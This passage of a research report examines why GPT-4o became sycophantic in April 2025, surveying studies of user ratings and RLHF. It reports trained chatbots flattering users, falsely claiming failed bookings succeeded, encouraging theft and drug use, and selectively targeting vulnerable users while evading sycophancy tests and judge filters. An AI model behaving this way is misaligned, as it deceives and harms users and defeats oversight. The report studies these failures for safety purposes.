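The method also appeared to increase use. The Journal reported that internal dashboards tracking daily active users showed a significant rise in engagement, and one person who worked on the model called it "a 'wow' bump". No figure accompanies the quotation, and GPT-4o's other changes, such as handling speech and images, could also have attracted people. Engineers kept using the signals in the post-training of later updates, despite warnings from some staff that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

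The March model fits the pattern. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, quoted OpenAI's announcement of "improved intuition and creativity" and fewer emojis, and noted that the model had just reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5, on LM Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. Within weeks users were complaining that it agreed with everything. The ranking shows that OpenAI was doing well on a measure of preference at about the time its users began to object, though it doesn't prove that the model was sycophantic.

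The Journal's account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check. On 2 May, OpenAI mentioned side-by-side comparisons only as a measure in A/B tests, though it listed whether users like the answers among the things its reward signals take into account. If the comparisons were part of the primary signal, the signal that was supposed to restrain flattery came partly from users' preferences. If they formed a separate signal, the thumbs ratings were added to an existing reward for user approval. In both cases, user approval was shaping GPT-4o well before April.

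In the invented example, suppose that comparisons already gave users' taste a weight of 0.25 in the March model, and that thumbs ratings favour the same answers. The candid answer then wins by about 0.64 to 0.51. Adding thumbs ratings raises the total weight on users' taste to 0.45, and the flattering answer wins by about 0.60 to 0.59. If the model had used no comparisons, the candid answer would still have won with a weight of 0.20 on thumbs ratings. So a modest increase in the weight on users' taste can suddenly change a model's behaviour, and the public's quick notice of the change doesn't show that its cause was new.

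The March model is also evidence that the thumbs signal wasn't the only cause of the sycophancy. According to the 2 May post, that signal arrived with HH, so it can't be why people already found the March model sycophantic.

The April episode looks more like a large step in a direction OpenAI had been moving for about a year than a separate accident. This conclusion depends on anonymous sources and on complaints from users who may not be typical. Sycophancy scores for every version of GPT-4o from May 2024 onwards would be a much better test. A smooth rise followed by a jump would support a gradual build-up, while flat scores until HH would suggest that the cause was particular to that update.

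### Was it the system prompt?

For about a day, many people outside the company thought the cause was a single line of instructions. A user known for tricking chatbots into revealing hidden text had extracted the system prompts from before and after the emergency patch, and Willison (2025) published the difference in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be warm but honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". McLaughlin's remark that the update had launched with a faulty system message seemed to confirm the theory.

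Willison first described the old wording as the prompt that caused the sycophancy. He later added a correction. OpenAI had confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers had reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. If they were right, earlier versions of GPT-4o had the same instruction without behaving as badly, so the instruction alone can't explain the sudden change. Lambert also pointed out that OpenAI had released a new model, not just a new prompt.

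The emergency patch doesn't help to identify the cause, because an instruction can suppress a habit that came from training. The old prompt may still have made things worse. A model that training has pushed towards pleasing people might respond much more strongly to an instruction to match their mood than an older model would. If a user was very excited about a discovery that would change physics, both the training and the prompt would have pushed the model to respond with excitement. Running HH and the March model under both prompts would separate the effects of the training and the prompt, and OpenAI could have done that in an afternoon.

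### Was it memory?

Memory is harder to dismiss as a cause because OpenAI itself named it. Lambert listed its parts as facts the model saves about a user, the user's standing instructions, searches through old conversations and possibly recent thumbs ratings. Together they can give the model a lot of personal material to use in flattery. If the woman with the café once told ChatGPT that she had dreamed of owning one since childhood, the model may have that fact in front of it when she asks about the price of a cup. A reply that builds on the dream will please her more than one that starts with her costs.

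OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The company's tests may not have been able to detect one. Offline evaluations with fixed questions normally include no user history. Lambert argued that testing memory properly would require invented users who cover the whole range of normal use, which is almost impossible. The A/B test involved real users with real histories, but its measures could not separate helpful personalization from flattery.

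OpenAI did not mention turning off memory in its account of the emergency response. If memory stayed on and the behaviour improved, stored facts alone cannot have caused the problem. They could still have made it worse for some people, especially those with long histories of personal conversation, and the way HH had learned to use them may also have mattered.

### Was the flattery there all along?

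Some of the sycophancy surely came from pretraining. A base model learns from text in which people often agree with and praise each other, and Georgetown Law cited research suggesting that sycophancy increases with a model's size. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model sometimes produces, so it could do little to increase flattery in a base model with no tendency to flatter.

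But a tendency already in the base model cannot explain why HH was worse than the March version unless the base model also changed. OpenAI described each GPT-4o update as involving new post-training and did not mention a new base model. The "fresher data" may be an exception, because recent internet text includes many conversations with ChatGPT, and a model trained on them could pick up the chatbot's manner. Fine-tuning is a more direct route, since OpenAI said that some of the ideal responses it uses there come from existing models. If a somewhat flattering model wrote some of those examples, its successor would start out flattering before any user rated its responses. OpenAI has not said what the fresher data was or which models wrote the examples, so both routes are guesses.

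Paid raters can reward flattery too. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that models trained to predict human preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. If OpenAI's primary reward signal relied on similar judgments, it would have restrained flattery only weakly. In the invented example, raters who like praise could explain why the main reward gives the flattering answer 0.60 instead of 0.40. This would add to the explanation based on user ratings by helping to show why the main reward favored the non-flattering answer by so little that those ratings could reverse the preference.

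Users may be worse judges of flattery than paid raters. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company by then, wrote in a comment quoted by Lambert that it matters whether the person choosing between two answers also wrote the prompt. He thought sycophancy probably results when one person does both, especially when that person is the user. A contractor who compares two replies about someone else's café isn't the one being complimented, but the café's owner is, and she is the one who judges the replies in ChatGPT's thumbs ratings and side-by-side comparisons.

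Schulman called the question understudied and offered no data. OpenAI could investigate it by asking contractors to judge a sample of answers that users had already rated. If the contractors scored the flattering answers much lower than the users did, the difference would roughly measure how much a person's judgment changes when the praise is for them.

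## Do users rate agreeable answers above accurate ones?

OpenAI's explanation of the April episode depends on its claim that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Researchers have tested this on paid raters since 2023 and, more recently, on people discussing their own quarrels and opinions. Most found that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This preference is moderate and depends heavily on the subject, and some experiments found the opposite.

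### What paid raters rewarded

The first large test came from Anthropic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all adjusted their answers to suit their users. One chatbot's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer. Developers had trained all five with human feedback, so the team investigated that feedback as a possible cause.

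They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was friendlier and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature counted:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

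Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they tie, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight the raters seem to have given that feature. Reward models use the same formula for comparisons, but here the difference in reward is written as a sum of nameable parts. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

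No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most influential features in every check, though sounding authoritative sometimes had a larger effect. Truthfulness also helped, so raters were rewarding both agreement and accuracy.

Anthropic described this dataset in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released, so the raters can't have picked up their preference for agreeable answers from ChatGPT.

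Sharma and colleagues also tested agreement against accuracy directly, using 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cats purr only when they are happy. They prepared several replies to a user who believed each one. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

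The 95% figure is for a reward model, not people. Crowd workers who compared a reply agreeing with a misconception to one that corrected and explained it usually chose the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the choice difficult by using the best of 4,096 attempts as each agreeing reply, and the workers could not look anything up. The test was easy in one respect, because the workers were judging replies to somebody else's mistaken belief, a situation that Schulman thought would produce less sycophancy.

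### Agreement when the user is right

Matching the user's beliefs is a poor measure of sycophancy, because users are often right. If the woman with the café says that her price is too low, a chatbot that agrees with her is accurate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The model's judgments matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test examples.

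They applied this to three collections of human choices: hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena (now called LM Arena), and Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. The gap in the last two columns is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap when a factual claim was valid | Gap when a moral claim was invalid |
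|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of that advantage came from cases where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that the data weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

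The exception is Chatbot Arena's results for invalid moral claims, in which someone defends a bad view of how they treated another person. Voters favoured the answer that agreed with the claim by a wide margin. The gap in Chatbot Arena also grew from 7.8 points on trivial claims to 16.3 on serious ones, whereas in hh-rlhf it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. The Chatbot Arena results matter for GPT-4o because OpenAI had used the site to judge whether its user signals were working.

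This difference is what Schulman's guess would predict, since Arena voters wrote the questions and the crowd workers behind hh-rlhf were only acting as users. But the datasets differ in other ways too. The two answers in an Arena contest usually come from different models, so voters may have preferred a better model that happened to be more agreeable.

A dataset can do harm even if most of the agreement in it is deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues pointed out that a model trained on many correct claims may learn that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with incorrect ones too.

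### People judging advice about themselves

Advice about a quarrel is a harder test, because the person rating it has something to lose. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the best-known experiments on this, three studies of 2,405 people in the United States with the analysis fixed in advance. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written a post on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers decide who is at fault in a dispute. Readers had judged the writer of every post to be in the wrong. Each participant saw a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

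People rated the quality of the sycophantic replies higher every time. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.64 and 0.90 points in the imagined disputes and 0.46 in the live chats, or between 9% and 15%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. The advice also changed their view of the dispute. After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves a full point more in the right.

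In one experiment, the researchers also varied the tone, from warm and human to neutral and machine-like. This made almost no difference to the ratings, which suggests that people were responding to the verdict rather than the tone.

The size of these effects depends on what the sycophantic chatbot was compared with. According to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released five months earlier, the other chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would like being told this, and some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, so the live experiment compares being defended with being condemned rather than flattery with accuracy. The imagined disputes come closer to comparing flattery with accuracy, if one accepts the verdict of Reddit's readers as the truth. The experiments had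 no neutral condition, though the team reported that people often read a neutral reply as approval.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence, while staying respectful. One was told to be mildly sycophantic and another strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions.

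People rated the objective version lower than the uninstructed one even though it disagreed politely. On five-point scales, after statistical adjustment, its ratings were 0.78 lower for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. In a separate test in which a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 82% of the time, the uninstructed one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

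These results do not prove that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, and a question about the working week has no correct answer. Naveed and Fain acknowledged that their instructions changed the tone as well as the amount of disagreement, so they could not tell which change had lowered approval of the objective version.

More surprisingly, neither sycophantic version earned significantly better ratings than the uninstructed model. That model already sided with users' stated opinions in 72% to 80% of test questions, so approval may level off once a chatbot is fairly agreeable. With about fifty people for each version, the study could also have missed a small gain. In OpenAI's A/B test, however, users preferred HH to the already agreeable March model. Either approval had not fully levelled off or users preferred HH for reasons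 other than its flattery.

People can also change their minds once they can compare chatbots. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a 2026 experiment in which 500 people had a short conversation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance, and the other 45% picked the neutral or challenging one. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

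Raters who prefer agreeable answers don't necessarily recognize them as sycophantic. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, reported on three experiments in which participants considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people called the sycophantic chatbot objective about as often as the non-sycophantic one. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, nevertheless said in a Stanford news report (2026) that users know models flatter them. Both may be true, since people can believe that chatbots flatter users in general and still think a particular chatbot is right about their own situation.

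### When flattery costs a chatbot trust

Some experiments point the other way. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), participants answered questions with definite answers, helped by either a chatbot built to be sycophantic or ordinary ChatGPT. After a compulsory first round, they could choose whether to keep using it. Those with the sycophantic chatbot said they trusted it less, and they were less likely to keep using it. A chatbot that endorses a wrong answer is unhelpful to users who want the right one and can check it.

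*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) describes an experiment with 224 people in which the chatbot could pay compliments, move its position towards the user's, or do both. When it moved towards their position in a neutral tone, people found it more authentic and trusted it more, but doing so while also paying compliments had the opposite effect.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split when 877 people rated chatbots in other people's conversations. Sycophancy separated into three parts. Excitement about the conversation was associated with favourable opinions of the chatbot, and obsequiousness, meaning excessive flattery and visible eagerness to please, with unfavourable ones. Uncritical agreement had no clear relation to either.

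These results suggest that users rate agreeable answers higher unless they recognise the agreement as flattery, which they rate lower. If so, training on user feedback should favour a chatbot that agrees subtly over one that gushes. HH gushed, which counts against this interpretation unless users liked its excitement enough to outweigh their dislike of its flattery.

The April complaints fit the study by Rehani and colleagues better, since the people who mocked the screenshots on X were, like its participants, reading other people's conversations. But some complaints came from people who had received the praise themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, quotes a user who wrote, "It's really annoying, and I can't trust its evaluation." About 1.29% of the discussions reported a similar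 loss of trust, while other users defended the chatbot's affirming manner, one of them speaking as a mental health professional. The percentage is weak evidence of how common the annoyance is among users who don't post.

Flattery may sway people even when they notice it. According to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a warning label changes how people see a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influences them.

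### Who clicks, and about what

Every participant in the experiments gave a rating, whereas ChatGPT's buttons record ratings only from people who choose to use them. Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages suggests that few do.

When so few people click, small differences in who clicks can make the ratings misrepresent what most users think. Suppose 10,000 people receive the same flattering answer, and 4,000 like it while 6,000 find it slightly off-putting. If one in 200 of those who like it clicks thumbs-up and one in 1,000 of the others clicks thumbs-down, OpenAI collects 20 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down. That is a 77% approval rate for an answer that most people disliked. If the people who disliked it were more likely to click, the ratings would understate approval instead. No published data show which group of ChatGPT users is more likely to click.

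A thumbs-down also has a narrower meaning than it seems to. Participants in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) readily used the thumbs to rate whether a response was helpful or relevant. When given scenarios they considered more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some skipped the thumbs and looked for another way to report it. Thumbs-down data may therefore contain too few of the worst answers. It may also miss answers that praise a user's delusion, because that user has no reason to click thumbs-down.

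Negative feedback does carry information. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined complaints and corrections that users typed during conversations and found that most of them followed an unsatisfying answer. Training on such feedback improved results on MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, but not on a more difficult benchmark.

The most detailed account of what goes wrong with thumbs comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving a commercial chatbot over successive versions. Its engineers built a model to predict thumbs-up clicks. When they used it to compare versions of the chatbot, it mostly agreed with their main reward model. They nevertheless decided against using it as a direct target for reinforcement learning, after an experiment failed, because the clicks were tied to the wrong things:

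- Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did reward the final answer, so the predictor preferred long answers to useful questions.
- Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Meta's heart-trained chatbot had learned to say goodbye for the same reason.
- The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor could score well by recognising the kind of task, without judging the answer.
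- The predictor leaned too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest response.

Of these faults, only the habit of clicking at the end of a conversation has much to do with flattery. But all of them are systematic, so they don't average out over millions of clicks as random noise would, and training on more data only reinforces them. The engineers kept the predictor in a smaller role, as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

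### How large is the bias, and how general?

Two of the main results can be put on roughly the same scale, although the studies measured different things. Cheng and colleagues' confidence interval for their live chats implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the sycophantic chatbot's 0.46-point advantage was about a third of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot would have given the higher rating about 59% of the time, counting a tie as half. The figure for hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, with ties left out, is also about 59%. The match is partly coincidence, since one figure compares people and the other compares answers.

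Under the formula for reward models, an answer preferred 59% of the time scores about 0.36 points higher than the alternative. A user would hardly notice that difference in a single answer, but it is enough for reinforcement learning to amplify.

The bias toward agreeable answers looks strongest where people defend their own conduct, and it can reverse where they need a correct answer and can check it. Community Alignment, the most international of the datasets, shows almost no such bias. The annotators' nationalities may explain this, but so may their instructions, since the dataset was designed to study differences in values. Most of the experiments with flattering chatbots recruited Americans.

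People do not seem to need prior experience with chatbots to prefer agreeable answers. The raters behind hh-rlhf showed this preference before ChatGPT was released, and the effects that Cheng and colleagues found remained after they controlled for participants' familiarity with AI. This is good evidence that approval was already a biased signal when OpenAI began to train on it. Whether months of using a flattering chatbot would increase the bias is still an open question, which only studies that follow people over time can answer.

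None of the experiments with flattering chatbots recorded thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks. Participants rated quality, trust or satisfaction, or chose between chatbots. A person who rates an answer five out of seven may not click either thumb, so the bias in the data OpenAI used could be smaller or larger than 59 to 41. Only OpenAI has the click data to measure it.

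## What does repeated training on user ratings do to a model?

Williams and colleagues ran the experiment closest to repeated training on thumbs ratings. They trained chatbots on the ratings of simulated users and released the work in November 2024, five months before OpenAI launched HH, the GPT-4o update.

The paper's summary on the forum LessWrong, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, includes a speculative remark that OpenAI and Google DeepMind might already be training on user feedback, because their models had gained more on Chatbot Arena than on fixed benchmarks. The Wall Street Journal's reporting a year later suggests that the speculation was right about OpenAI.

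### The training loop

The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. They then repeated four steps:

1. The current model talks to a large batch of simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had written about 130,000 opening situations, and none came up twice in a run.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions describe what this user wants to hear.
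3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations get a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. The rest get no label.
4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that needs only single labelled answers, makes the model more likely to give the thumbs-up answers and less likely to give the others. The updated model goes back to the first step.

The researchers converted rankings into thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because language models were very bad at giving ratings only occasionally. As a result, one conversation in eight gets a rating, a far higher share than in real use, and some conversations always get a thumbs-up, even if all of them were poor.

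The team stopped training when the average rating levelled off and evaluated the version with the highest rating, as a company probably would. A simpler method, which only trains the model to imitate the best-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly, so the outcome doesn't depend on KTO.

### What the model learned in four settings

| Setting | Opening situations | Turns per conversation | What simulated users rated highly |
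|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | 1 | Support for a harmful habit or plan |
| Booking | 12,800 | 2 | Hearing nothing about errors |
| Advice on actions | 25,600 | 2 | The conversation that followed a risky choice |
| Politics | 12,800 | 1 | Agreement with their ideology |

Before training, the model behaved well in almost every setting, though it sometimes lapsed when giving advice and often agreed with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on.

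In therapy-style conversations, users described a struggle in one of twelve areas, such as gambling, smoking or anger. One user, a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit, wrote that she might take medicine from work and sell it to buy more tickets. The trained model called her plan clever, told her she was only borrowing against future winnings and advised her on how to hide the theft.

In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, and the booking tool always failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to keep asking for details without mentioning the failure. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the plan, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The model's standing instructions included a reminder that users would not know about an error unless the model mentioned it, which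 made concealment easier than it needed to be.

The political users were liberals, conservatives, socialists and members of the alt-right, and the trained model agreed strongly with all of them, however extreme their opinions.

In the advice setting, users were undecided about doing something risky, such as trying online bingo or neglecting their medication. After the model's first reply, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and a random draw weighted by that estimate decided whether they did. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model being trained learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to take the risk.

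Some of these habits carried over to other settings. The model trained only on giving advice also lied consistently when the researchers tested it on booking tasks.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answer. That is unrealistic for therapy, since many people would prefer an honest reply to one that encourages their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore simulated a mixed group, in which most users wanted the chatbot to talk them out of the habit and a minority wanted it to approve. Before each conversation, the model received notes describing users in the minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and those in the majority as independent.

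Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice. In a run with 10% of such users, the researchers compared two versions of the same man, with the same methamphetamine addiction and the same message, whose descriptions differed only in two lines about his character. The model told the version described as dependent to take a small dose to get through the week, and helped the other plan to stay clean.

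An invented example shows why averages hide this. Suppose the 2% of users who are gullible rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 3 and honest advice 9. A model that is honest with everybody averages 8.88, and one that adapts to each group averages 9. An A/B test might miss so small a gain, and a developer who noticed it would count it as an improvement. But training works on individual conversations, and with each gullible user the encouraging reply beats the honest one by six points.

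The share of vulnerable users made almost no difference to how badly the model treated them. The team suggested in its LessWrong post that their absolute number probably matters instead, since a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris. If 2% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 were similarly vulnerable, that would be ten million people.

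The model also learned to target vulnerable users without being told that anyone was gullible. In one variant, the only clue was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, shown by details such as a red stethoscope cover or a blue stress ball. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster from the colours than from descriptions of the users' character, perhaps because the word "gullible" prompts a safety-trained model to be careful. In another variant, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to work out what users wanted during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and, by mistake, in 20% of those with the others.

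ChatGPT's memory could supply similar cues, and OpenAI combined a memory change with the new thumbs signal in HH. Nobody outside the company knows whether HH treated users differently based on what it had stored about them, but the experiment makes this worth checking. OpenAI said only that it had no evidence of a broad effect from memory, so memory could still have affected a few people.

### Why standard tests missed it

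Williams and colleagues gave the trained models one test of toxic language and two public tests of sycophancy developed by Sharma and colleagues. In one sycophancy test, a user includes a guess with a quiz question. In the other, a user says whether they like a poem, argument or mathematical solution, then asks for comments on it.

Sycophancy and toxicity scores hardly changed. When every user rewarded harmful answers, both scores rose slightly for the models trained on therapy and politics. The model trained on risky advice scored lower for sycophancy than before training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

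A quiz question carries no sign of a gullible user, so it doesn't set off the behaviour. A reader on LessWrong proposed adding such a sign to the tests. One of the researchers guessed the scores would then look much worse, but doubted this would catch everything. Developers would also have to know which sign to add, and few would think to include a user's favourite colour.

HH was a different case because many users noticed its flattery, and an ordinary sycophancy test would have had a fair chance of detecting it. But a model trained on thumbs ratings that passes such a test may still treat some users badly.

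Reading a model's reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In the most extreme case, the model wrote that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the man it was advising. Only one of 20 samples advised him against taking it. The researchers had used a very insistent prompt to get detailed reasoning, and written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect what produced the answer.

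### Safety training and a judge

Companies would not train on raw ratings alone, so the team tried two safeguards. One continued safety training by mixing two public datasets of human preferences about safe and helpful answers into every round. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when the data made up 75% of the training material. But it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

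The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to filter out harmful conversations before training, whatever their rating. The researchers tried having it use a general question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried adding the rejected conversations to the thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

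In the booking setting, it made the behaviour harder to spot. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, which users would have discovered anyway, and instead steered them away from booking. The judge still let many of these conversations through, even though it could see the failed tool calls and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

The therapy and politics results are more troubling because the judge worked as intended. The conversations it kept were far milder than the model's usual output, yet the model trained on them still became harmful. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model learned which way to shift its answers from the differences between acceptable ones. For example, users might always rate "your café plan is promising" above "your café plan is workable". A judge would have no reason to reject either reply, but a model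 trained on many such pairs may later call a ruinous plan brilliant.

Researchers have since found a similar effect without user ratings. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes models that became more sycophantic after training on pairs of answers written by other models, although no single pair contained an obvious case of sycophancy. This happened with direct preference optimization, a common method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model, and with six related methods. Filtering helped only when it removed a large part of the data.

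Meta had the same problem with real users. Han and colleagues tried to stop their reward model from penalising justified refusals by removing unsafe examples with a light safety filter, but this helped only marginally. They kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

### How optimisation magnifies a small preference

Why should a slight bias in ratings produce such a marked change in behaviour? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. They considered an ideal version, in which the chatbot maximises its reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Training then changes the probability of each answer $y$ like this:

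$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{b\, r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, $b$ is how hard training pushes, and $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the user believes something false, and the model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its answers. Training changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{br}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the model never agrees to begin with, $p$ is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

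If a model flatters in 10% of its answers, and every flattering answer scores 0.05 higher than every candid one, as in the invented business plan example, then under the formula one round of training with $b$ at 10 raises the share of flattering answers to 15%.

Shapira and colleagues analysed a single round, but the formula also covers repeated rounds if the raters' preferences stay the same. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by the same factor, so the share of flattering responses rises from 15% to 23%, 33%, 45% and 58% over four rounds. Five rounds of weak training have the same effect as one round that is five times as strong. A company that retrains on fresh ratings can therefore change its model a lot without ever choosing a strong setting.

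More pressure can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose candid answers all score 0, while 95% of flattering answers score −1 and the other 5% score 3. Flattering answers score lower on average, and training with $b$ at 0.5 makes them rarer. With $b$ at 1 they become more common, because the few high-scoring flattering answers now outweigh the many low-scoring ones. A developer who checked only the mean reward would have expected flattery to become rarer.

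The reward model gets its bias from the raters. Shapira and colleagues showed that, given unlimited data and raters whose choices fit the standard formula, the model's average score favours agreement exactly when the raters' average log-odds do. The log-odds of a preference $P$ are $\log(P/(1-P))$, which gives heavy weight to near-unanimous choices, so strong rejection of a few outrageous answers can outweigh a mild preference for agreement elsewhere. For example, if 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, the average comes out slightly in favour of correction.

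They then tested public reward models on factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. They also had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where endorsements had the higher average reward and fell on the rest.

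Optimisation does not always make a model more sycophantic. On most of these questions, the reward favoured correction and pushed the model towards the truth. But factual questions are the easy case, and these reward models don't predict thumbs-up clicks. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person often shares the mistake in the prompt. Like Schulman, who suggested something similar after the April episode, they did not test the idea.

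### Training methods that reduce sycophancy

The mathematics also gives a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{b}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example with the 0.05 lead, the penalty is exactly 0.05. Shapira and colleagues proved that the penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping agreement at its starting level, but they did not train a model with it. It also requires a detector that can tell when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. That is feasible for quiz questions, but for a quarrel between friends, the developer would first have to decide who was at fault, and the model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

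In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained models with five rewards instead of one. The rewards were for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the supplied context, keeping a consistent position, not agreeing for its own sake and getting the facts right. Sycophancy fell on all their measures in five base models. It also fell by up to 17 points on a public test in which users suggest an answer in advance, a kind of pressure absent from the training.

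*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes another approach, which uses the model's own answers as the training target. The model first answers a plain version of a prompt, then learns to give the same answer when the prompt also contains something that might sway it, such as the user's opinion.

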